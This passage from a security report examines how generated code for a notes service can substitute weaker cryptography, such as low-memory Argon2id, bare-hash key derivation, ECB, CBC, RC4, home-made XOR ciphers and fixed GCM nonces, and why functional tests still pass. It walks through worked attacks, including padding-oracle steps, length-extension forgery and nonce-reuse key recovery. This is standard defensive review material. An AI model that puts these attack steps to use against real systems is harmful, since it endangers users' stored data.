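                  passes=2, lanes=1)
```

This is the mildest of the substitutions. The record still has a salt and a work factor, and each guess still requires some memory, but an attacker can guess about five times as fast.

A mistake with units can make Argon2id much weaker. RFC 9106 and many libraries count memory in kibibytes, so a developer who wants 64 MiB has to write 65536. Code that passes 64 gets 64 KiB, which the RFC permits with four lanes. If the guess rate rose in proportion to the reduction in memory, the attacker would finish the list in under a minute and a half. Stored Argon2id hashes usually include their settings, so a reviewer can spot the mistake by reading one.

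Adding passes doesn't fully make up for less memory. Ten passes over 19 MiB compute nearly as many blocks as three passes over 64 MiB, so they take about as long on a graphics card. But a custom chip needs less than a third of the memory for each guess.

### Why memory cost blunts parallel hardware

A graphics card can guess passwords quickly because it has thousands of simple arithmetic units that run in parallel. A SHA-256 or PBKDF2 guess needs very little memory, so each unit can work on a separate guess. PBKDF2 makes each guess take longer, but all the units can still work at once.

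With Argon2id at 64 MiB, the card runs out of memory first. The RTX 4090 has 24,563 MB, enough for at most 383 guesses at a time. Those guesses also share the card's memory bandwidth. For every new 1 KiB block, the card reads an earlier block and writes the new one, and in the second and third passes it also reads the block it is about to replace. Each guess therefore moves 512 MiB of data. At 1,700 guesses per second the total is about 910 GB per second, close to the roughly 1,000 GB per second the card's memory can deliver, so extra arithmetic units would go unused.

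An attacker could build custom hardware, as Bitcoin miners did for SHA-256, but a chip for Argon2id needs the same large amount of memory for each guess it runs in parallel. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption* cites a model that used mining hardware to estimate an attacker's strength and found that memory-hard functions raise the cost of guessing substantially. This protection depends on the amount of memory used. *Open Sesame* (2016), an overview of Argon2 and the competition that selected it, reports efficient attacks on scrypt with graphics cards when its parameters are small, and on bcrypt with FPGAs, which are chips that can be reconfigured for a specific task. Bcrypt at cost 12 is therefore weaker than it appears in the table.

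Specops also tested Argon2id on an ordinary server processor, which made 730 guesses per second, compared with 490 for eight RTX 5090s together. The two tests used different cracking programs, so the comparison is uncertain, but if the result is typical, an attacker gains little from graphics cards over the kind of hardware the defender already owns. Specops doesn't give the Argon2id settings. Its graphics cards made about 61 guesses per second each, a small fraction of the older RTX 4090's rate at 64 MiB, so either the settings were much heavier or the program ran poorly on those cards. The company's headline ratio, that Argon2 was 451 million times slower to crack than SHA-256, therefore shouldn't be applied to the notes service; the like-for-like ratio is 13 million.

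The chips in AI data centres might speed up attacks on Argon2id somewhat, because its speed depends on memory and these chips have a lot of fast memory. Specops concluded from its earlier test that AI hardware is no threat to password hashing, after finding that Nvidia's H200 computes SHA-256 at only about half the speed of an RTX 5090. That test didn't include Argon2id.

### Official work factors

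Recommendations differ by more than a factor of 100, even for the same function.

| Guidance | PBKDF2 with SHA-256 | bcrypt | Argon2id |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 600,000 iterations | Cost 10, ideally 12 or more | 19 MiB and 2 passes, or 46 MiB and 1 pass |
| RFC 9106 | None | None | 2 GiB and 1 pass, or 64 MiB and 3 passes |
| Whited's IETF draft | 600,000 iterations | Cost 12, existing systems only | 2 GiB and 2 passes |
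| NIST SP 800-132 (2010) | 1,000 iterations | None | None |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 (2025) | No fixed number | No fixed number | No fixed number |

OWASP's Argon2id and bcrypt figures appear in NHI Mgmt Group's *argon2id bcrypt and scrypt choosing the right password hash*, and the engineering notes *password hashing* attribute the 600,000 iterations to OWASP. According to *the complete guide to password hashing*, OWASP lists five Argon2id settings that trade memory against processor time and treats them as equally strong. Its minimums for the three functions also allow similar guessing rates on the RTX 4090, between 6,600 and 13,400 per second, which is close to the target of 10,000 that the *Minimum Password Settings* page appears to use.

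The largest disagreement is over the iteration count for PBKDF2. SP 800-132, NIST's recommendation for deriving keys from passwords, sets a minimum of 1,000, so generated code that uses 1,000 meets an official minimum. An attacker needs 19 seconds per account at that count and three hours at the count OWASP recommends. Under SP 800-132, developers should also choose the largest count that users will tolerate, and NIST plans to revise the document, so its minimum is a poor guide to current practice.

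SP 800-63B-4, NIST's rules for login systems, became final on July 31, 2025. The previous edition suggested at least 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2. The new one gives no number and instead recommends a work factor as high as practical without harming the server's performance, to be raised as computers get faster. This advice won't go out of date, but it gives reviewers no specific value to check a setting against.

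NIST and OWASP also prefer different functions. OWASP recommends Argon2id first, and PBKDF2 for organisations that need validated modules. NIST recommends an approved scheme, and the only one it approves in SP 800-132 is PBKDF2.

Whited's IETF draft requires about 108 times as many Argon2id block computations as OWASP's 19 MiB setting, partly because OWASP sets a minimum that a small web server can meet. The notes service's setting of 64 MiB and three passes falls between the two.

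Salt length matters less. NIST's login rules allow 32-bit salts, while SP 800-132 requires 128 bits. With 100,000 accounts, random 32-bit salts would leave about one pair of users sharing a salt, which would save an attacker the work on one account. A 128-bit salt avoids this and takes 12 more bytes per record.

### A bare hash as a key derivation function

The weaker version of the notes service also replaced HKDF:

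```
note_key = sha256(master_key)
```

HKDF's extract step turns the secret into an intermediate key, `prk`. The notes service needs only one block of output from the expand step, but a program that needs more can chain further blocks:

```
T(1) = HMAC(prk, info || 0x01)
T(2) = HMAC(prk, T(1) || info || 0x02)
```

Each block depends on the previous block, the label `info` and a counter, and the program takes as many bytes as it needs. With SHA-256 the limit is 255 blocks, or 8,160 bytes.

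#### Separation between keys

Without a label, the service's token key would be the same as its note key. A company might reasonably copy the token key to a separate login server, and someone who broke into that server could then read the notes.

Without a label, the service can't later switch to a fresh encryption key unless it replaces the master key. The missing label is also a problem for a developer who tries to repair the CBC encryption by adding HMAC, because that combination needs two independent keys. Splitting the 32-byte hash in half would give two keys, but it would reduce AES-256 to AES-128.

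Developers sometimes add a label by hand:

```
note_key  = sha256(master_key + "notes")
token_key = sha256(master_key + "tokens")
```

This restores most of the separation. One remaining weakness is *length extension*. SHA-256 processes its input block by block, and its output is its full internal state after the last block. Someone who knows `note_key` and the length of the master key can continue from that state and compute the hash of the same input followed by padding and extra text, without knowing the master key. In the notes service, this matters only if the attacker can make the program derive a key under a label that includes the padding and extra text, which is unlikely with fixed labels. HMAC's second, outer hash prevents length extension.

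Joining variable-length strings can also be ambiguous. If the label is a user name followed by a purpose, "ann" with "notes" and "an" with "nnotes" give the same input and therefore the same key. HKDF doesn't prevent this mistake inside `info`, so the developer has to separate the fields or include their lengths with either HKDF or a plain hash.

#### Uneven input

Some secrets are unpredictable without being uniformly random. In a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, for example, two computers agree on a secret number over a public connection. That number may fill 256 bytes, but only certain values can occur, so some of its bits are easier to predict than others. A program that used the first 32 bytes as a key could get one with a slight pattern.

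HKDF's extract step condenses an input such as a Diffie-Hellman secret into a key that looks uniform. SHA-256 also mixes its whole input, and nobody has a practical attack on keys made by hashing a Diffie-Hellman secret with it. A bare hash mostly just gives less assurance, because its security argument generally depends on modeling SHA-256 as an ideal random function. The argument for HKDF can rely on weaker assumptions, especially when the program supplies a random salt.

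#### Passwords

HKDF is no better than a bare hash when the secret is a password. Suppose the notes service encrypted each user's notes with a key derived from their password using HKDF. An attacker could derive a key from each guess, try to decrypt one note with it, and immediately tell from GCM's authentication tag whether the guess was right.

Each guess would take about six SHA-256 block computations, so an RTX 4090 should manage around 3.7 billion guesses per second and finish the candidate list in about 40 milliseconds. HKDF's salt would stop precomputation, just as it does in a login record, but would not slow the guessing. The correct design uses both functions:

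```
root      = argon2id(password, salt, memory=64 MiB,
                     passes=3, lanes=4, length=32)
note_key  = hkdf_sha256(root, info="notes", length=32)
index_key = hkdf_sha256(root, info="search index", length=32)
```

Argon2id makes each password guess slow and memory-intensive. HKDF then derives as many separate keys as the program needs from the result, so the user waits for Argon2id only once.

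#### Random secrets

A random master key has too many possible values for an attacker to try them all, even when the hash is fast. One RTX 4090 would need about 7 quadrillion years to try every 112-bit value against SHA-256, and 112 bits is NIST's threshold for using an ordinary hash. The notes service's master key has 256 bits.

If the service derives only one key from its random master key, using `sha256(master_key)` weakens the design only slightly. The model should still disclose that it departed from the request, and the code will need to change as soon as someone adds a second use. If the service already derives two keys this way, the weakness is serious, because the keys are identical.

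A value named `master_key` isn't necessarily random. Programs often read such a secret from a configuration file, where somebody may have typed a phrase like `notes-prod-2026`. The bare hash turns that phrase into 32 bytes that look like an AES-256 key, but an attacker who has one encrypted note can search for the phrase at billions of guesses per second. A key derived with HKDF would have the same flaw. The remedy is to generate the master key with a random number generator, or to treat the phrase as a password and run it through Argon2id.

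## Deprecated and home-made encryption in place of authenticated encryption

Even with a sound key, the safety of each note depends on how the notes service encrypts it. The design calls for AES-256-GCM, but generated code may instead use AES in a weaker mode, an outdated cipher or an improvised scheme. All of these can encrypt and decrypt a note, but they lose different protections.

### What AES-256-GCM guarantees

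Someone without the key learns nothing from a GCM ciphertext except the length of the note, which is the same as the ciphertext's. They also can't change the ciphertext, the nonce or the identifier without the service detecting it. Dworkin points out that if decryption fails, at least one input is definitely not authentic, but if it succeeds, the assurance is strong but not absolute, because a forger could in principle guess a valid tag.

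GCM doesn't guarantee that a note is the latest version. Someone with write access to the database can put back last month's nonce, ciphertext and tag for the same note, and the service will accept them. To prevent this, the service could include a version number in the associated data and keep the current number where the attacker can't change it.

In the table, the attacker has copied the database and can write to it. Unless otherwise noted, the program uses a fresh random nonce or initialization vector wherever the scheme takes one.

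| Encryption | Hides the text in a stolen copy | Detects changes | Ties a note to its row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM as designed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AES-256-GCM without the identifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| AES-CTR or AES-CBC alone | Yes | No | No |
| AES-ECB | Partly, because equal blocks show | No | No |
| DES-CBC | Only until someone searches for the key | No | No |
| RC4 with one key for all notes | No | No | No |
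| Repeating-key XOR | No | No | No |
| AES-256-GCM with a fixed nonce | No | No | No |

### AES without authentication

#### ECB

ECB (electronic codebook) encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks, both within a note and across all notes encrypted under the same key.

Suppose every note in a user's diary begins with either `Mood today: good` or `Mood today: bad`, the second followed by a space so that both openings are 16 bytes long. Someone with a copy of the database sees two different first blocks, can count how often each occurs, and can see on which dates the user switched between them.

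An attacker with an ordinary account can go further, because the service encrypts everyone's notes with one key. The attacker saves a note that begins `Mood today: good`, looks up its first ciphertext block and searches for that block in other people's rows. This is a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker chooses a text and sees its encryption. Mouha (2022) writes in *Status Update on the Review of the NIST Block Cipher Modes* that NIST's basic encryption modes are secure against this kind of attack, "except ECB".

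ECB also lets someone with write access change the diary without knowing the key, by copying the encrypted block for a good mood over the block for a bad one.

Mouha and Dworkin (2024) reviewed NIST's modes in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. According to a forum summary, *NIST publishes report on Block Cipher mode*, they recommend that NIST consider disallowing ECB for encrypting secrets but not yet deprecate the other basic modes, which are still widely used. NIST says that its confidentiality-only modes, including CBC and CTR, generally have security vulnerabilities, and that it will consider deprecating them once it has a suitable replacement. An assistant that uses CBC is therefore using a mode from a current standard, but that mode was not designed to detect changes to the ciphertext.

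#### CTR, with one alteration worked by hand

AES-CTR (counter mode) encrypts the way GCM does but doesn't produce a tag. It uses exclusive-or (XOR) to combine the note with a *keystream*, a sequence of unpredictable bytes. Decryption XORs the ciphertext with the same keystream.

Take a note that reads `Door code: 0417`. The attacker knows that the twelfth byte holds the character 0 and wants it to say 9. Computers store the character 0 as the byte 30 in hexadecimal and the character 9 as 39, and 30 XOR 39 is 09. Suppose the keystream byte at this position is A7:

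```
character "0"        30
keystream byte       A7
stored ciphertext    97    = 30 XOR A7
attacker's change    09    = 30 XOR 39
altered ciphertext   9E    = 97 XOR 09
after decryption     39    = 9E XOR A7, the character "9"
```

The attacker replaces 97 with 9E in the database. They can do this without knowing the key or the keystream byte, which cancels out whatever its value. The user then reads `Door code: 9417`, and the service cannot detect the change.

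GCM encrypts the note the same way, so the same change to the ciphertext would produce the same change in the text. The tag prevents the service from accepting it. For a note and an identifier that each fit in one block, GCM computes the tag as

tag = A·H³ ⊕ C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ M

Here ⊕ is XOR. A is the identifier and C the ciphertext, both padded with zeros to 16 bytes, and L is a block that records their lengths. H is a secret value, the *hash subkey*, which the program gets by encrypting a block of zeros with AES. M is a secret mask that depends on the nonce. The dot stands for multiplication in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements. In this field, addition is XOR, and the product of two nonzero elements is never zero.

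The attacker has replaced C with C ⊕ D, where D is 09 in the twelfth byte and zero everywhere else. When the service recomputes the tag, it gets

new tag = tag ⊕ D·H²

D isn't zero, and H is zero for only about one key in 2¹²⁸. For any other key, D·H² is nonzero, so the new tag differs from the stored one and decryption returns an error instead of the note. The attacker could get past this check by also XORing D·H² into the stored tag, but computing that product requires H, which nobody can work out without the AES key if the program uses each nonce only once.

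In longer notes, a forger can change several blocks and hope that the differences cancel. Dworkin puts the chance of success at roughly *n*/2ᵗ for *n* blocks and a *t*-bit tag. With the design's 128-bit tag, the chance for a 4 KB note is about 2⁻¹²⁰.

The protection also depends on the program checking the tag. If code encrypts with GCM but decrypts without verifying the tag, the user gets the same `9417` as with plain CTR. In CIPHER, Manolov and colleagues label this "missing authentication" and reserve "no authentication" for encryption that has no tag.

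#### CBC

CBC, the mode in the weaker version of the notes service, doesn't produce a keystream, so changes have a different effect. To decrypt a block, the program runs AES in reverse and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block:

Pᵢ = AES⁻¹(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Flipping a bit in one ciphertext block therefore flips the same bit in the next block of text and scrambles the text of the altered block. In a long note, the user would probably notice 16 bytes of garbage. But the first block of text has no ciphertext block before it, so the program uses the initialization vector, which the database stores beside the note. XORing the twelfth byte of that vector with 09 changes the door code to `9417` without scrambling any text.

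A lack of authentication can also cost CBC its secrecy. Notes rarely fill a whole number of blocks, so the program adds *padding*, usually one byte of value 01, two bytes of value 02, and so on. If the program reports bad padding differently from other errors, an attacker can use those reports to decrypt a block:

1. Put a made-up block in front of the target block and have the service decrypt the pair.
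2. Change the last byte of the made-up block until the service stops reporting bad padding. The last byte of the result is then almost certainly 01.
3. XOR that last byte with 01 to get the last byte of AES⁻¹ of the target block. XOR this with the ciphertext byte that really came before it, which gives the last byte of the text.
4. Repeat for the next byte, aiming for padding of 02 02.

Each byte takes at most 256 attempts, so a 16-byte block takes at most about 4,096. The attacker doesn't need to see any decrypted text. A background job that indexes notes and logs padding errors would be enough if the attacker could read the log.

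TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, had this problem for years. *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* (Böck, Zauner and colleagues, 2016) lists four attacks on CBC in TLS and its predecessor, SSL. The paper attributes them to the way TLS used CBC, including loose padding rules and computing the authentication code before encrypting, rather than to CBC itself. Careful programming can prevent the attacks, but the paper cites evidence that this is extremely hard to get right.

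### DES and RC4

DES, the US standard before AES, has a 56-bit key, which is short enough to find by trying every key. In the previous section's hashcat benchmark, an RTX 4090 made 6 billion guesses per second against the old Unix password scheme, which runs DES 25 times per guess. At that rate, about 150 billion DES operations per second, one gaming card could try all 2⁵⁶ keys in under six days, while AES-256 has 2²⁰⁰ times as many keys.

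Triple DES applies DES three times with different keys, which makes a key search impractical, but it keeps DES's 8-byte block. In CBC mode, two ciphertext blocks under one key are likely to match by chance after about 2³² blocks, or 32 GiB of data, and each match reveals the XOR of two plaintext blocks. A small notes service may never store that much under one key, so Triple DES is a milder substitution than DES, though it also lacks an authentication tag.

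RC4 is a stream cipher, which means it produces a keystream directly from a key. The keystream isn't quite random. For example, its second byte is zero for about one in 128 keys, twice as often as it should be. Someone who sees the same text encrypted under many keys can use such biases to recover the text. Böck and colleagues note that implementers could work around the CBC attacks but could not mitigate the weaknesses in RC4. Internet standards now prohibit RC4 in TLS.

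A more immediate problem for the notes service would be that RC4 takes a key but no nonce, so a program that passes it `note_key` for every note gets the same keystream every time. Anyone who knows the text of one note can XOR it with its ciphertext to recover the keystream, then read every other note up to that length.

### Home-made ciphers

#### Repeating-key XOR

```
for each position i in the note:
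    ciphertext[i] = note[i] XOR note_key[i mod 32]
```

XOR with a random key, known as a one-time pad, is perfectly secret if the key is as long as the message and the program never reuses any part of it. The code above repeats its 32-byte key within any note longer than 32 bytes and uses the same key for every note.

XOR is its own inverse, so each known character of a note gives the attacker one byte of the key. An attacker who saves a 32-byte note and looks up its ciphertext can recover all of `note_key`, then read and rewrite every note in the database. The master key stays secret because `note_key` was derived from it with HKDF, but that doesn't protect the notes. An attacker who knows none of the text can still XOR the ciphertext with a copy of itself shifted by 32 bytes. This removes the key and leaves two pieces of the note XORed together, which the attacker can often separate using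 ordinary language patterns.

#### A keystream made from hashes

A more sophisticated version generates the keystream with SHA-256:

```
block = sha256(note_key + nonce)
for each 32-byte piece of the note:
    output (piece XOR block)
    block = sha256(block)
```

Each keystream block in this code is the hash of the one before it. If an attacker knows or guesses the first 32 bytes of a note, perhaps because the service starts every note from a template, XORing them with the ciphertext gives the first keystream block. Hashing that block gives the second, and repeating the step decrypts the rest of the note. The attack works even though the code uses a modern hash, a secret key and a fresh nonce, and its output looks random.

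Computing each block as `sha256(note_key + nonce + counter)`, with fixed-length fields, repairs this and makes the scheme resemble counter mode with SHA-256 in place of AES. Nobody has a practical attack on the repaired version's secrecy, though its security depends on treating SHA-256 as an ideal random function. A reader has to know the attack on the original version to tell which of the two is safer. Both versions also lack an authentication tag, so an attacker can change `0417` to `9417` just as they can under AES-CTR.

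### Sound parts joined wrongly

#### SHA-256(key || message) in place of HMAC

A developer who notices the missing tag may ask for one, or the assistant may add it unprompted:

```
tag = sha256(key + message)
```

The code looks like a message authentication code, since nobody can compute the hash of the key and the message without knowing the key. But it is vulnerable to length extension, which lets an attacker forge messages. The previous section described this weakness for derived keys, where it seldom matters.

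Suppose the notes service should authenticate its login tokens with HMAC-SHA-256 but uses this code instead. The key is 32 bytes long, and the user Ben has a valid token for the 16-byte message `user=ben&admin=0`. SHA-256 works on 64-byte blocks and fills the last one with a byte of value 80, some zeros and the input's length in bits. The input here is 48 bytes, or 384 bits, which is 180 in hexadecimal, so the padding is 16 bytes long and completes exactly one block:

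```
message    user=ben&admin=0
padding    80 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 01 80
addition   &admin=1
```

The tag is SHA-256's entire internal state after that block. Ben loads his tag into a SHA-256 program as the starting state and processes one more block, which contains `&admin=1` and the padding for a 72-byte input. The result equals the hash of the key followed by all three lines above, so Ben has a valid tag for a longer message without knowing the key. If the service accepts the odd bytes in the middle and uses the last value of `admin`, it will treat Ben as an administrator. He needs to know the key's length, but he can try a few lengths until one works.

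HMAC hashes twice:

HMAC = SHA-256(K₂ || SHA-256(K₁ || message))

K₁ and K₂ are the key, padded to a full block and XORed with two different constants. The outer hash hides the inner hash's state, so Ben can't extend the inner one. He could extend the outer hash, but the service computes it only over K₂ and a 32-byte value, so a hash of anything longer would never match one of the service's tags.

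#### Associated data that the code drops

```
def encrypt_note(note_key, note, note_id):
    nonce = random_bytes(12)
    ciphertext, tag = aes_256_gcm(note_key, nonce, note)
    return nonce, ciphertext, tag
```

This function accepts the note's identifier but never uses it. The cipher, key length, nonce and tag all match the design, and a reader who sees `note_id` in the first line may assume the function passes it to the encryption call. The matching decryption function also omits the identifier, so every note decrypts normally.

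Suppose Ana owns note 17 and Ben owns note 42, and someone with write access swaps the encrypted contents of the two rows:

| Row | Owner | Stored before | Stored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Ana | N₁, C₁, T₁ | N₂, C₂, T₂ |
| 42 | Ben | N₂, C₂, T₂ | N₁, C₁, T₁ |

When Ana opens note 17, the service computes a tag from the nonce N₂ and the ciphertext C₂. For a short note, that tag is C₂·H² ⊕ L₂·H ⊕ M₂. It doesn't depend on the row, so it equals T₂, and the service shows Ben's note to Ana. Ben likewise sees Ana's note. If Ben can write to the database, he can make this swap himself to read other people's notes, because the service decrypts them for him.

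In the original design, the tag for row 42 includes the term A₄₂·H³, and the tag for row 17 includes A₁₇·H³. After the swap, each recomputed tag differs from the stored one by (A₁₇ ⊕ A₄₂)·H³. The identifiers differ, so this difference is nonzero, and both notes fail to decrypt.

Dropping the associated data is a weaker substitution rather than misuse, because GCM does not require associated data but the request specified it.

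The design itself has a gap, because the identifier ties a ciphertext to a row but the service looks up the row's owner in another column. Someone who can rewrite that column can assign note 17 to Ben, and the tag will still match. Adding the owner's identifier to the associated data would close this gap. An attacker who can overwrite Ana's login record could still log in as Ana, and no choice of associated data for the notes can prevent that.

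### The right algorithm with a repeated nonce

```
NONCE = bytes(12)      # twelve zero bytes
ciphertext, tag = aes_256_gcm(note_key, NONCE, note,
                              associated_data=note_id)
```

This is misuse rather than substitution, but it does more damage than switching to CBC with a random initialization vector, which still hides the notes from someone who has only a copy of the database.

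#### What a repeat reveals

GCM's keystream depends only on the key and the nonce. If two notes share both, they also share the keystream, and XORing the ciphertexts cancels it:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who knows m₁ can recover m₂. As with RC4, a fixed nonce lets the attacker save one long note of known text and then read every other note up to that length.

The tags reveal more. In the tag formula, the mask M also depends only on the key and the nonce, so it cancels too. For two short notes,

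T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (A₁ ⊕ A₂)·H³ ⊕ (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H² ⊕ (L₁ ⊕ L₂)·H

The database contains every value in this equation except H. The equation is cubic, so it has at most three solutions, and a computer can find them quickly. Longer notes give an equation of higher degree, but Böck and colleagues report that the list of candidates is usually short. A second repeated pair gives another equation, and the real H solves both.

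H depends only on the key, so one repeated nonce affects every note under that key, including those with unique nonces. For any stored note, the attacker can compute A·H³ ⊕ C·H² ⊕ L·H, XOR it with the tag to get that note's mask, and then make a valid tag for any ciphertext and any identifier. Swapping rows 17 and 42 works again, because the attacker can recompute both tags. A stolen copy still doesn't reveal the text of notes with unique nonces, but an attacker with write access and an account can now have the service decrypt it.

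*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) found that one of 56 compiled Rust programs used the same nonce twice to encrypt the same text, once with associated data and once without. The XOR of the two ciphertexts, c₁ ⊕ c₂, is therefore zero and reveals nothing new, but the authentication tags differ. The program used ChaCha20-Poly1305. Under GCM, the two tags would give an attacker an equation for H, the authentication key.

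#### How nonces repeat in practice

Experienced developers make this mistake too. In January 2016, Böck and colleagues tested the 48 million internet addresses that accepted secure web connections and found 184 devices that repeated GCM nonces. Of these, 23 always sent zero, and 84 sent a random value once and zeros afterwards. The affected sites included pages of Visa and the German stock exchange.

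The researchers suspect that some devices ignored an error. An older version of the OpenSSL library got the first nonce from a random number generator and, in one place, didn't check whether the call had succeeded. If the generator failed, the program would use whatever was in memory. Testing can easily miss a fault like this. According to NIST slides on validating cryptographic modules, laboratories check nonce uniqueness by inspecting the implementation, and it is "not machine tested".

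Random nonces can also repeat by chance. A set of *q* random 96-bit nonces contains about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, which gives the first section's estimate of *q*²/2⁹⁷. The chance of a repeat depends heavily on the number of random bits. For comparison, TLS 1.2 fixes 32 bits of each GCM nonce for the whole connection and varies only 64.

| Encryptions under one key | 96 random bits | 64 random bits |
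|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (1 million) | 2⁻⁵⁷ | 2⁻²⁵ (1 in 34 million) |
| 2²⁸ (268 million) | 2⁻⁴¹ | 0.2% |
| 2³² (4.3 billion) | 2⁻³³ (1 in 8.6 billion) | 39% |
| 2³³ (8.6 billion) | 2⁻³¹ | 86% |

Code that fills eight bytes of the nonce at random and pads the other four with zeros falls into the right-hand column. The nonce is the correct length for GCM, so the library raises no error. If only four bytes are random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 notes. A timestamp in whole seconds repeats whenever the service saves two notes in the same second.

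More than 70,000 servers in the survey appeared to choose their 64 bits at random. Böck and colleagues considered an attack on these servers unlikely, since it would take terabytes of traffic over one connection, but they still recommended using a counter instead.

The cap of 2³² encryptions per key constrains very busy services. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called it a significant problem. One proposed solution derives a new key along with each nonce. Preuß Mattsson calculates in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that GCM with random nonces provides less than 128 bits of security, whatever the length of the AES key.

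A designer who doubts that the program can keep its nonces unique can specify AES-GCM-SIV, which Gueron (2017), in *aes-gcm-siv*, suggests wherever there is "the slightest doubt" about uniqueness. AES-GCM-SIV computes a tag over the message first and uses that tag to start the encryption, so repeating a nonce reveals only whether two messages, with their associated data, are identical. It processes each message twice, and encryption runs at about two thirds of GCM's speed, but the extra time would hardly be noticeable for short notes.

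### The case against home-made cryptography

Running a cipher can show that it decrypts what it encrypts, but not that no attack exists. Confidence in a scheme has to come from elsewhere, such as years of failed attacks by specialists or a proof that breaking the scheme would require breaking one of its parts. A scheme that an assistant improvised for one request has neither. The common advice never to write your own cryptography is more precise as a warning against schemes that lack such evidence. Taken literally, it is too broad, because every program that calls a cipher has to make some decisions about keys, nonces and what to authenticate.

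Some improvised schemes, such as the hash keystream with a counter, may well keep data confidential. But that scheme differs by only a few characters from the version that exposes the rest of the note, and a developer who can't find the flaw in the weaker version has no good grounds for trusting the other. The developer also gains very little by taking the risk when a library offers AES-256-GCM in a single call.

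Respected schemes are compositions too. GCM combines counter mode with a hash built on multiplication, and HMAC is two calls to a hash function. AES-SIV, a relative of AES-GCM-SIV, combines AES in counter mode with CMAC, a message authentication code made from AES. Slides from the software company ForgeRock (2018) call it "simple and provably secure" and say that developers can substitute other ciphers and authentication codes, "with some caveats". If a library lacks GCM, combining AES-CBC with HMAC as the FIDO Alliance describes is also sound.

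The reply holds for compositions that follow a published construction exactly and meet the conditions of its proof. Those conditions are easy to break. If a developer replaced CMAC in AES-SIV with `sha256(key + message)`, the proof would no longer apply. It requires a function whose outputs look random even to someone who has seen many of them, and length extension lets an attacker predict new outputs of `sha256(key + message)` from old ones.

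Publication alone doesn't make a scheme secure either. TLS was a public standard written by specialists, and it still combined CBC with its authentication code in the wrong order. Several cryptographers have called GCM "fragile", according to Böck and colleagues, and the 184 devices show why.

A reviewer of generated code should therefore ask which specification each construction follows. If the code or the assistant's report names one, the reviewer can compare the code with it line by line, and many specifications include test vectors for checking the output. If neither names one, the reviewer would have to analyse the scheme as a new cipher, which takes far more skill than replacing it with the AES-256-GCM call the developer asked for.

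## Why functional tests accept the weaker code

A developer who receives the weaker version of the notes service will probably run its tests, and the tests will probably pass. A *functional test* checks whether code gives the expected result on ordinary inputs, such as whether a saved note opens again, and the weaker code does. It falls short only when someone attacks a copied or altered database, which ordinary inputs don't test.

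### Requirements that unprotected code meets

The usual requirement for encryption is that decrypting an encrypted message with the same key returns the message:

decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

A *round-trip test* checks this equation for a few keys and notes. The following program passes:

```
def encrypt(key, note):
    return note

def decrypt(key, ciphertext):
    return ciphertext
```

Here encrypt(k, m) and decrypt(k, m) both return m, so the equation holds for every key and every note, and testing more notes can't expose the problem. Even if someone proved mathematically that this code meets the requirement, the database would still hold every note in readable form.

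The equation only requires the second function to undo the first. Base64, repeating-key XOR, AES-CBC and AES-GCM all satisfy it, as does any other transformation paired with its inverse. The test is worth running, since a cipher is useless if the notes can't be recovered, but it can't rank these schemes by strength.

Login has two requirements. The right password must work, and every wrong one must fail:

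verify(p, store(p)) = true

verify(q, store(p)) = false for every q ≠ p

Storing the password itself meets both:

```
def store(password):
    return password

def verify(password, record):
    return password == record
```

Strictly speaking, this code meets the second requirement better than Argon2id does, because two different passwords never share a record in plaintext storage. The design's Argon2id records have 256 bits, and there are more than 2^256 possible passwords, so some must share a record under the same salt, although nobody will ever find such a pair.

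A developer can add a test that the stored value differs from the password, or that the ciphertext differs from the note. The two programs above would fail this test, but Base64 would still pass. Another test might check that two users with the same password get different records, but salted SHA-256 would pass that too.

None of these tests detects the work factor, which changes how long a login takes but not its result. A test with a strict time limit could even favour the fast hash. Timing a login would expose a bare SHA-256 call, but a slow login doesn't prove that guessing is slow:

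```
sleep(0.1)
record = sha256(salt + password)
```

Every login now takes at least a tenth of a second, but an attacker who has stolen the database can skip the delay in the first line and compute only the second.

### Secrecy as a claim about attackers

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, gave secrecy its standard definition. Encryption is *semantically secure* if an eavesdropper who has the ciphertext can efficiently work out nothing about the message that they couldn't have worked out without it. They proved that a scheme has this property if no feasible attacker can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. Their paper concerned public-key encryption, but the same idea applies to the notes service, where cryptographers usually state it as a game:

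1. The attacker chooses two notes of equal length.
2. The service picks one of them at random, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which note it was.

The attacker may also ask for encryptions of any other notes. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so the scheme keeps notes secret if every feasible attacker does only negligibly better than that:

| Requirement | Must hold for | Statement |
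|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Every key k and note m | decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m |
| Secrecy | Every feasible attacker A | Pr[A guesses right] − 1/2 is negligible |

To test correctness, a developer picks a key and a note. To test secrecy, the developer would have to pick an attacker, which is a program with a strategy. Three of the weak schemes from the previous section lose to very short programs:

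- **ECB.** The attacker submits one note with two identical 16-byte blocks and one with two different blocks, then checks whether the first two ciphertext blocks match.
- **Repeating-key XOR.** The attacker submits 64 zero bytes, and 32 zero bytes followed by 32 ones, then checks whether the two halves of the ciphertext match.
- **The keystream made by hashing the previous block.** The attacker submits the same two notes, hashes the first 32 bytes of ciphertext and checks whether the result equals the next 32.

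The third attacker wins because XORing with zeros exposes the keystream. The first two do no better than chance against that scheme, so a developer would see it pass unless they also knew the third attack and tried it. Such a test can prove that a scheme is insecure, but passing it shows only that the attackers in the test failed.

Adding more functional tests doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a program encrypts each note correctly with AES-256-GCM, then appends the 32-byte key to the result. Its decryption function rejects the note unless the last 32 bytes match the key, then removes them and decrypts as usual. Tests would show that notes come back intact, a wrong key fails, any altered byte causes an error, and encrypting the same note twice gives different results. They would all pass even though every database row contains the key that decrypts all the notes.

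#### Faults that one run can't show

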